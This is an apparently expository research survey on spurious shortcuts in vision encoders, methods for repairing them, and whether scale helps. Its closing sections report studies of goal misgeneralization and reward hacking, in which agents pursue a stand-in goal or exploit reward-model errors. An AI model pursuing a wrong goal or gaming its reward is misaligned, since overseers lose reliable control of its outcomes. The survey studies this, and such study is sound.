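Delzer and Bender tested DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on five image collections. Each collection had a spurious feature:

- the brightness of the background, when the task was to judge the brightness of a small square
- the opacity of a watermark, when the task was to recognise smiling faces
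- a person's gender, when the task was to recognise blond hair
- the hospital of origin, when the task was to find breast cancer in tissue
- the size of an ovarian follicle, when the task was to judge its stage of growth

They made two versions of each of the first four, for nine datasets in total. These versions had only 1,000 images each for training and validation, and the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The team trained ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch. One scored 97.5% on validation images of the squares but 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers from every group, where guessing would score 50%.

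The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups in each dataset. Each figure is an average of the study's published results. The last two columns cover only the five datasets for which the team could infer usable group labels from heatmaps.

| Method | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Five datasets, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
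| No repair | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

CFKD, which does not use group labels, had the highest score on six of the nine datasets. It did not improve the classifier on one version of the tissue images, where DFR did best. P-ClArC was the only explanation-guided method that improved the classifier on every dataset.

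CFKD had more help than the other methods because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which could already do the task without the shortcut. The team generated four altered pictures for each training and validation image, and a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 of them for most datasets. CFKD also required the most computing. Bender helped develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of it.

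The results probably understate how well DFR can work. To give every method the same data, the team built DFR's balanced sets from images the classifiers had already trained on. In most cases the set had 32 images and the classifier already got them all right, which left almost no error to learn from. The follicle data had a balanced set of 372 images, and the classifier got only 81.6% of them right. There, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

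Inferring labels from heatmaps worked well only for background brightness. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the team marked clusters by hand on plots, already knowing which feature they were looking for. In one version of the smiling data, only six of the 30 images they labelled as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged in that group. They got no usable labels for gender because the heatmaps of those faces often clustered by background colour instead. Some tissue images clustered by a black bar that covered part of the picture. A developer who did not know what to look for might have found these features interesting, but they got in the way of repairing the shortcut the team was targeting.

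Mislabelled images also made it hard to choose good settings. On the smiling data, RR-ClArC scored 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with inferred ones. The team had tried a setting that would have roughly matched the true-label score, but wrong labels in the validation set led them to pick a worse one.

These tests were deliberately hard, and the repairs might do better with more data or with probes on a good pretrained encoder. But developers often choose a pretrained encoder because they have few images of their own. Repairing each classifier separately would therefore repeat work and probably fail in some cases, which strengthens Kauffmann and colleagues' argument for a shared repair.

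### Rail tracks and freight cars

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which Bender also co-wrote, applies CFKD to a probe on a foundation model. The team trained a linear probe on DINOv3 embeddings to tell freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, without planting a shortcut. They then used a public sparse dictionary with 6,144 entries, made for CLIP, to look for one:

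1. They fitted a formula that predicts the probe's score from the activations of the dictionary entries. The fit penalises the use of many entries, so it leaves a short list.
2. For each photograph and each entry on the list, they moved the activation to the highest or lowest value seen in validation images, whichever pushed the score towards the other class.
3. If the formula predicted a different answer, an image generator drew the altered photograph from its changed CLIP embedding.
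4. They gave the new picture to the real probe and also computed its CLIP embedding. They counted the picture only if the probe's answer had changed and the chosen activation had moved in the intended direction.

The fourth step makes a large difference. In a separate test, the team planted a shortcut by filtering the training data so that water jets distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. The formula predicted 309 changed answers for an entry automatically labeled "hertfordshire", but only four passed the check. For the water-jet entry, 92 of 444 passed, which put it at the top of the ranking.

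For freight cars, the top entry was labeled "bin". Rail tracks came next, with 40 confirmed changes, followed by graffiti. Researchers had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars, but the tracks were new. The labels alone would have been misleading. The "bin" entry changed the body of the car, which is relevant evidence. The "tracks" entry represented a view straight down a receding rail line, and many of its generated pictures contained no car, yet the probe classified them as freight cars.

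The paper's first author looked at the pictures before and after each change and marked tracks as spurious. The team then ran one round of CFKD, which retrained the probe on additional generated pictures and left DINOv3 unchanged. They divided the test photographs into four groups by type of car and whether tracks were present. Average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

That improvement is too small to show much. The original probe misclassified only two of the 45 photographs with tracks. Correcting one of the 28 freight cars with tracks would raise the average by about 0.9 points, so the whole gain of 0.8 could come from a single photograph. The fireboat test gives better evidence that the repair works, although its shortcut was artificial. Accuracy on photographs without a water jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%.

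### Judging a direction once

The freight-car method could also offer a compromise between repairing the encoder and repairing each classifier separately. A dictionary entry has the same meaning for every classifier on the same encoder, so a person can judge each entry once instead of every generated picture. With 5 entries, 10 classifiers and 100 pictures for each combination of entry and classifier, this reduces the number of judgements from 5,000 to 5. Developers would still have to repair each classifier, but they could use the same judgements for all of them.

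Judging whole directions instead of each picture saves labelling, but it can repair less when the directions mix several features. The team measures a repair by how much of the gap between the original accuracy and 100% it closes. On the squares, judging directions closed 80.1% of the gap, about the same as judging each picture (79.2%). On the blond-hair task, it closed only 20.9%, compared with 32.7% for judging each picture. Developers also could not reuse every judgement across tasks, because rail tracks are a shortcut for recognising freight cars but good evidence for recognising a railway line.

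### Comparing the two routes

The same team compared the two approaches on two tasks. In one condition, they subtracted the spurious direction from the embeddings, which could be done once for all users of the encoder, and refitted the probe. In the other, they left the embeddings unchanged and repaired the probe with CFKD.

| Task | Gap closed by editing the embeddings | Gap closed by CFKD |
|---|---|---|
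| Brightness of a square | 53.4% | 84.7% |
| Blond hair | 22.6% | 70.6% |

The team's explanation is that a foundation model spreads a concept over several directions, so removing one leaves the others. This is plausible for the blond-hair task, which used CLIP, but less convincing for the squares, where the encoder was a small network the team had trained to output the square's brightness and position.

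The comparison also favours CFKD because only CFKD added generated pictures, up to 1,000 of them, checked by a model trained on unbiased data. Subtracting a direction is also a less thorough edit than LEACE. The results come from a single run, and each encoder had only one task, so the experiment could not show the main advantage of a shared repair.

Apart from accuracy, the two routes differ in what they ask of people:

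| | Editing the encoder | Repairing each classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must know of the flaw | One team, if others adopt its edited encoder | Every team, unless they share findings |
| Data needed | Usually images with and without the feature, once | Group labels or a teacher, for every task |
| Side effects | Changes scores in other systems and may remove a feature they need | Limited to one classifier |
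| Tasks served | Any task that does not need the feature | One |

Whether to repair the shared encoder or each classifier depends mainly on how many tasks need the feature. This favours repairing the encoder in PubMedCLIP, where few tasks need the writing on X-rays, but not in CLIP, where many tasks need the ability to read. CLIP's developers could publish an edited version alongside the original, but each downstream developer would then have to know enough about the flaw to choose the right one.

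A proper test of the case for shared repair would use one encoder, such as CLIP, and several classifiers. Printed words would be a shortcut for some classifiers, as with the trucks, evidence for others, such as one that identifies shops from their signs, and irrelevant to the rest. One team would edit the encoder once, and other teams would repair the classifiers separately. Both approaches would use the same total number of labelled images. The team editing the encoder should not see some of the tasks in advance, because much of the case for shared repair concerns future uses. Some of the other teams should not be told about the shortcut, because real developers often don't know about it.

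The researchers would then measure average group accuracy on every task and count how many answers change when existing classifiers receive the edited embeddings. Repeating the experiment with two, five and twenty tasks would show how many tasks are needed before repairing the encoder takes less work than repairing each classifier, and how much accuracy is lost on tasks that depend on the feature.

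## Whether larger and more varied training data reduces shortcuts

If training on enough data prevented shortcuts, developers would have fewer to repair. Encoders trained on web data handle many unusual images better than older classifiers. But a bigger training run usually combines more examples, more varied examples and a larger model, and these affect shortcuts in different ways.

### Chance correlations and shared ones

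More examples shrink chance correlations. If two features are unrelated in the world, their correlation in a random sample of n images is typically about 1/√n. This is about 0.1 for 100 images, which a model might exploit, and 0.001 for a million.

Collecting more data from the same source does not weaken a correlation that exists in it. Suppose 95% of the polar bear photographs on the web show snow. A sample of 100 of these photographs includes about five without snow, and a sample of a million includes about 50,000. The larger sample gives the model more chances to learn what a polar bear looks like without snow, but snow is an equally useful clue during training on either sample.

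More varied data can change the share of bear photographs that show snow. If that share is 95%, adding an equal number of zoo photographs, only 20% of which show snow, lowers it to 57.5%. Filtering can also change the mix. Using a larger model doesn't change the data, but it provides more capacity to represent the bear as well as the snow.

### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

Researchers test robustness with altered versions of ImageNet that contain, for example, sketches, artworks or objects photographed from odd angles. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP models lose less in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

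They measured effective robustness, because models that are more accurate on ImageNet usually do better on the altered versions too:

effective robustness = accuracy on the altered test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

The function β, fitted to models trained on ImageNet, predicts a model's accuracy on the altered test from its accuracy on ImageNet. Suppose β predicts 63% for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the altered test then has an effective robustness of 6 points, the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy on the altered test.

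To test whether captions cause the improvement, the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and captions with CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

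They also trained an encoder with SimCLR on 15 million Flickr photographs without the captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the altered tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions. Different prompts and contrastive losses did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier studies had already ruled out the number of examples, because training on a random subset of the same data changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

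Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more robust because its training data is more diverse. Their experiments support the claim that the image source matters, but the team did not measure diversity or vary it separately from other properties of the data. The CLIP models they trained from scratch on the captioned ImageNet photographs were also weak, reaching at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet unless they added template captions containing the class name.

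### Overlap between training and test images

CLIP might do well on sketches simply because its web training data contains the same sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, have near-duplicates in the LAION-400M collection, compared with 0.04% that have them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a copy in the collection and 35% of those that had nothing similar in it.

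*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* tested whether CLIP is robust because its training data, LAION, contains images similar to the test images. For each test image, the study removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image, so the remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. CLIP models retrained on this data lost some accuracy on certain tests, but their overall accuracy remained high, so similarity to the test images explains only part of CLIP's robustness.

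Removing the nearest matches for each test image from the training data eliminates close copies but not correlations that run through the whole collection. If most photographs of polar bears show snow, the link between polar bears and snow remains almost unchanged.

The team also found that a model trained on 100 million LAION images, selected for their similarity to six ImageNet tests, was about as accurate as one trained on twice as many. Extra data can evidently add little to benchmark accuracy. But the team used the test images to select the training data, so the result does not show which data would help with other tasks.

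### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The altered ImageNet tests mostly target the weaknesses of classifiers trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test built around CLIP's weaknesses.

They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) on the photographs and kept the classes whose accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy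 and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

This table shows zero-shot results for several CLIP models and results for two models trained on ImageNet's labels. The models chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The drops were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
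| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered more strictly) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

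Training on five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by only one or two points. Moving from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14 on the same data nearly halved it, and stricter filtering also helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that model size and data quality matter more than the amount of data.

Their supplementary results make the case against more data less clear. A ViT-B/16 trained on 140 million pairs from DataComp-1B dropped 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the full collection, which is about ten times as large. But the models' names indicate that the second also processed about 13 times as many examples during training, so longer training may explain some of the improvement.

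Raw drops in accuracy can also be misleading. The accuracy of a ViT-B/32 trained on 14 million pairs fell by only 14.3 points, from 25.9% to 11.7%, but the model lost more than half of its correct answers. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold when checked with effective robustness.

The comparison with ImageNet models is less fair because the team chose the photographs using a CLIP model's mistakes, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage. ImageNet-A similarly favours CLIP because it was built from a ResNet-50's mistakes. Averaging over 80 prompts, instead of using the one prompt from the selection step, reduced the original CLIP model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points. The best CLIP model tested, a ViT-H/14 trained on five billion filtered pairs, dropped 6.6 points, less than any ImageNet model in the study.

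Background may not explain the whole drop, either. A vulture in the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched and partly hidden by branches. Even ImageNet models, whose mistakes were not used in the selection, lost 8 to 20 points.

Other evidence does suggest that the link to backgrounds comes from web data. Wang and colleagues used a search tool for AI training images to count photographs of 44 of the animals. For 36 of them, the easy background was more common than the hard one. For example, the search found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that models learn these backgrounds from a pattern found across the web.

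Models with different designs also tend to depend on the same cues. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how strongly a range of models relied on the common spurious cues for each ImageNet class. The per-class results had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

Models trained on less data sometimes rely less on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a related model trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million, was less sensitive to the background. But its design also differs from CLIP's, so the result does not show that training on less data helped.

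### Why more of the same data may not help

Wang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of CLIP, a strong link between objects and backgrounds survives in a large training set. Each image–caption pair has an object feature and a background feature, and both affect the image and the caption. The background agrees with the object in a share p of the pairs. If p is close to 1 and the background signal is strong enough, the model's error rate on images with a contradictory background is at least 1 − Φ(κ), where

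κ = [(1 + σ²) − (2μp − 1)] / √[(1 + σ²)² σ² + (2μp − 1)² s²].

Φ gives probabilities under the normal distribution. The object signal has strength 1 and spread σ, and the background signal has strength μ and spread s. In effect, the model weights the object by 1 + σ² and the background by 2μp − 1.

With σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p close to 1, the weights are 2 for the object and 3 for the background. When the background contradicts the object, κ is (2 − 3) / 2.5 = −0.4, and the model misclassifies at least 66% of images. When they agree, the signals add up, and the model classifies at least 98% correctly.

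Neither weight depends on the number of training pairs. A larger training set only makes the bound more exact, by shrinking the small error term that the formula omits. The proof covers linear encoders and an almost perfect correlation, so it cannot show how much a larger network or a more moderate correlation would help.

A test on real networks gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object, and each kind appeared on its own background colour in 80% of its training images. When the colours changed, models fine-tuned with CLIP's training method were no more robust than models fine-tuned with labels in the ordinary way, even if the captions named the background colour.

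### Printed text and OpenCLIP

More data can also strengthen a model's response to a spurious feature. In the printed-word test by Lin and colleagues, OpenCLIP, the model trained on LAION-2B, scored higher than OpenAI's CLIP. The team also tested models trained on two samples of unfiltered web data:

| Training data | Pairs | Similarity to printed words | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web data | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
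| Unfiltered web data | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% |
| OpenAI's data | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |

The comparison of CLIP with OpenCLIP does not show what caused the difference. LAION-2B is about five times larger than OpenAI's collection, comes from different web pages, and was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, which favours captions that repeat text in the image. The two samples that were not filtered with CLIP are a better test of scale. In that comparison, ten times as much data was associated with a stronger response to printed words and much better object recognition.

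These scores are raw similarities, and some models may give higher scores to all matching pairs, so subtracting the score for an incorrect word would measure reading better. The sticky-note test also showed that a model that responds more strongly to printed words is not always easier to mislead.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these models date from 2021 to 2023, but tests from 2025 showed similar limits. Dreyer and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP and found that the larger models represented a wider range of concepts and were consistently better at telling real examples of a class from spurious look-alikes. But ambiguous words and printed text still misled the larger models. Qraitem and colleagues found that pasted logos and text misled even the largest encoders they tested.

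CLIP's weakness can also carry over to systems that add a language model. In a version of the animal test with 20 possible answers, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, while that of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1%. LLaVA lost a quarter of its correct answers and CLIP lost about a sixth. Newer chat models do better on at least one related test, the sticky-note photographs, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 outscored every version of LLaVA.

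The evidence on newer image-only encoders is more mixed. The DINOv3 probe for freight cars, for example, relied on rail tracks but misclassified few photographs that showed them. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, still uses CounterAnimal. Testing an image-only encoder on CounterAnimal requires a probe, and the probe's training photographs may introduce their own background correlations.

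### Which shortcuts shrink with scale

Scale works best against correlations that arise by chance. Models also seem to rely less on backgrounds when they are larger or trained on better-filtered data, but adding more data from the same source helps much less. This is plausible because the web contains some photos of polar bears on grass, and a larger model may be better able to learn from them.

Scale is less likely to reduce reliance on printed text. Training rewards reading whenever captions repeat the words in an image, so a more capable model may just become better at reading. Changing the captions or filtering out image-caption pairs that match only through the printed text would address the cause more directly.

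A large encoder cannot prevent shortcuts that come from a downstream developer's own data. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly when researchers trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and left the encoder unchanged.

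## From inherited shortcuts to wrongly learned goals

A shortcut makes a classifier mislabel some inputs. An agent takes a series of actions toward an outcome, so a shortcut could make it skilfully pursue the wrong outcome, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. They have produced goal misgeneralization in video games and simulated mazes, and something close to it in robots. It is much less certain that shortcuts inherited from a pretrained encoder can cause it.

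### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team then put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

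Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent gets low reward in a new situation while still acting capably, but appears to pursue a different goal. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with its probability under a fixed policy that has no goal. This works in a small grid world but requires a list of possible goals, which is hard to write for a realistic environment.

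Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that a failure only counts as goal misgeneralization if the model is still capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that took the wrong order, it kept following and collected repeated penalties while still navigating the terrain well, which is goal misgeneralization. When the team flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which does not count because it could no longer navigate.

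Their definition is not limited to agents, so a truck probe that relies on the logo might qualify, because refitting it on a few balanced photographs could correct it. But the probe only outputs a wrong label, whereas an agent can use all its other skills to pursue the wrong goal.

### How an encoder could cause it

The argument has four premises:

1. An encoder represents a stand-in more strongly than the intended target.
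2. A policy, the part of an agent that chooses actions, or a reward model, which scores behaviour during training, comes to rely on the stand-in when developers build it on that encoder.
3. The stand-in and the target go together in training but not in use.
4. The agent keeps its skills and uses them to pursue the stand-in.

Policies and reward models would fail in different ways. Suppose a robot must fetch a toy garbage truck, and its reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the camera image and the caption "garbage truck". The image encoder outputs (truck, 2 × logo), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 otherwise, and the caption's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The reward is 0.98 for a truck with a logo, 0.6 for a truck without one, and 0.8 for a card showing only the logo. If the training room contains cards and plain trucks, the robot learns to fetch cards because their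 reward is higher. This is goal misspecification, since the reward itself is wrong.

If every logo in the training room is on a truck, the reward never favours the wrong object. But a policy that uses the same embeddings may still learn to look for logos, and later fetch a card that has one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty reward and a wrongly learned goal can occur together.

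### Do encoders favour stand-ins?

There is good evidence for this in image recognition, where CLIP matched trucks by their logos and pathology encoders grouped tissue by hospital. There is also evidence that agents are drawn to some features more than others, but most of it comes from networks that learned perception and action together.

In one test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses, then let each choose between objects in 276 pairs. The agents were drawn most strongly to crosses. A single score per object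 predicted the preferred one in 89.7% of pairs left out of the fitting. These results suggest that agents acquire stable preferences for particular features, but which feature they prefer seems to depend on the details of the setup.

*DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for simulated bodies that must walk or run in front of distracting scenery, included a pretrained encoder. Encoders that preserved enough detail to rebuild the image, including DINO, led to worse policies. This shows that irrelevant detail can lower reward, but there was no sign that the bodies pursued the scenery.

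### Do reward models and policies take over the preference?

Linear probes inherit an encoder's biases when the probes' training data allows it. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) builds a similar reward model, in which a linear layer turns the last internal state of a pretrained vision-language model into a score.

The most direct evidence of inheritance comes from text models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The pretrained language models already differed in this way, and the difference persisted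 when the team trained its own reward models with identical data and settings. This is strong evidence that reward models can inherit a preference, but preferring freedom to love is not a shortcut like relying on the truck logo.

CLIP can also serve directly as a reward model. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with rewards based on how closely its image matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot reached a 100% success rate on five of eight poses, as judged by one member of the team. It never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

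For kneeling, three smaller versions of CLIP produced 0% success and the largest 100%. Success also depended on the scene's appearance, rising from 36% with the simulator's original colours to 91% with more realistic ones, and to 100% when the camera angle was improved too. The reward therefore depended on features unrelated to kneeling. The robot failed to kneel as a result, but the team reports no other goal that it pursued instead. They attribute the failures to CLIP's limited abilities and leave open how reliable such rewards remain when an agent optimises hard against them.

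Later work suggests that some reward models are unreliable. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained to assemble a nut earned increasing reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task, because the model often reported success too early. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it there, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored it 5 out of 5. Agents evidently exploit errors in reward models, but neither example shows that a shortcut in the image encoder caused the error.

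A policy's robustness depends on which of the encoder's outputs it uses. *The Temporal Trap* (2025) trained a robot arm on 20 demonstrations of pushing a cube into a marked outline. When the policy used DINO's summary token, the arm often moved almost at random if the lighting changed or new objects appeared. When it used the tokens for individual patches, the arm solved every task under the same changes.

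### Robots that carry out the old task

Many robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They provide the best evidence that a stand-in can stop matching its target outside video games.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace the problem to the way laboratories pool their data. Each laboratory has its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the camera angle reveals the task. For two collections that share neither tasks nor viewpoints, the link between task and viewpoint is

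I = 4 / (C + 4),

where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the two collections, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each collection, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every term is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

The team tested this on a real arm with the pretrained policy π0. They fine-tuned it on one object filmed from one camera position and a second object filmed from another, then swapped the positions. The arm often did the task that went with the camera position instead of the one in the instruction. People rated its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6, and it succeeded 20% of the time. After the team added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both positions, the rating fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. The team hadn't replaced the encoder,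 so new data was enough to remove the shortcut.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept the scenes of a standard simulated benchmark but gave the robots new, feasible instructions. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the policy OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task 0.4% of the time and the task it had originally learned in that scene 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, a newer policy, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. On one set, the team also removed the object that the old task involved:

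| Policy | Did the new task | Did the old task | Did the new task, old object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 80.7% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 34.4% | 19.1% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 24.4% | 56.9% | 54.4% |

The results for π0.5 come close to goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it. The model could do the new task more than half the time when the old object was removed, but with that object in view it usually did the old task, and did it well. OpenVLA-OFT rarely managed the new task even without the old object, so its failures are at least partly due to a lack of skill. Removing an object also makes the scene less cluttered, which may account for some of the improvement.

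Here the robot relies on the familiar scene instead of the instruction, and the team blames the robot data and the small share of the input that is text. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them, so training gave the policy little reason to use language. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that robots were drawn to learned positions much more than to objects of the same colour or shape as the target. These failures can occur even if the encoder has no flaw.

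### Objections

Later training may override the encoder's biases. In *DMC-VB*, encoders trained by behaviour cloning, which teaches a network to copy recorded actions, discarded the background object and the agent's colour. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites several studies in which robot training weakened abilities inherited from the pretrained model. Such training could presumably weaken inherited shortcuts too.

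Brown and Young provide some evidence to the contrary. They trained most of their agents on one goal and then on another, and the agents kept valuing features of the first goal that the second one lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and the second goal's new feature much less, which resembles feature suppression in encoders. But these agents had already learned to pursue something in the first stage, whereas pretraining teaches an encoder only to represent images.

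A second difficulty is that many of the failures involve lost skill. The arm that moved at random, for example, was not pursuing any goal. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested 15 pretrained vision models under changed lighting, textures and distractors, and found that even models designed for robot control did not necessarily perform well. They measured how well the policies generalised, which doesn't show whether a failing robot was pursuing a different goal.

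The difference matters because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, if an agent plans with a biased reward model, improving its knowledge of the world reduces clumsy failures but makes it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by scoring the trained policy on the suspected stand-in, using levels where the stand-in and the target differ. A policy that scores well on the stand-in and badly on the target has learned the wrong goal, while one that scores badly on both has lost its skill.

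The most serious objection is that the full chain, from inherited shortcut to wrongly learned goal, is an extrapolation. Most studies of encoders go no further than classifiers. The clearest studies of wrong goals use networks trained from scratch, and the robot studies attribute the problem to the demonstrations. Burns and colleagues did compare encoders, but those encoders differed in many ways at once.

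### An experiment that changes only the encoder

Brown and Young's mazes would suit a direct test because it is easy to see whether an agent reaches an object. Shape would be the target and colour the stand-in. Researchers would pretrain one encoder on maze images and estimate its colour direction from pairs of images that differ only in colour. They would then make copies of the encoder that multiply the colour component by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and change nothing else, as the toy encoder doubles the logo.

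For each copy, the researchers would freeze the encoder and train perhaps ten agents from different random starting points to reach a red cross, using the same mazes and the correct reward. In the test, each maze would contain a red ring and a blue cross, and they would record how often the agent reached each one first and how often it reached neither. They would also give a duplicate of each agent a little extra training on blue crosses, to check that it could still learn the intended task quickly.

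If the encoder shapes the goal, agents should choose the red ring more often as the multiplier increases, while the share of mazes in which they reach nothing stays about the same. If that share rises instead, the encoder has damaged their skill. If neither changes, the policy's training has overridden the encoder.

Multiplying a component is artificial, and a policy network could learn to undo it. A more realistic experiment would pretrain SimCLR with and without random colour shifts, which change how much colour the embedding keeps, though they may change other features too. Repeating both experiments with a trainable encoder would test whether further training undoes these changes. Adding a few mazes with blue crosses to the training set would show how much corrective data it takes to change the goal.
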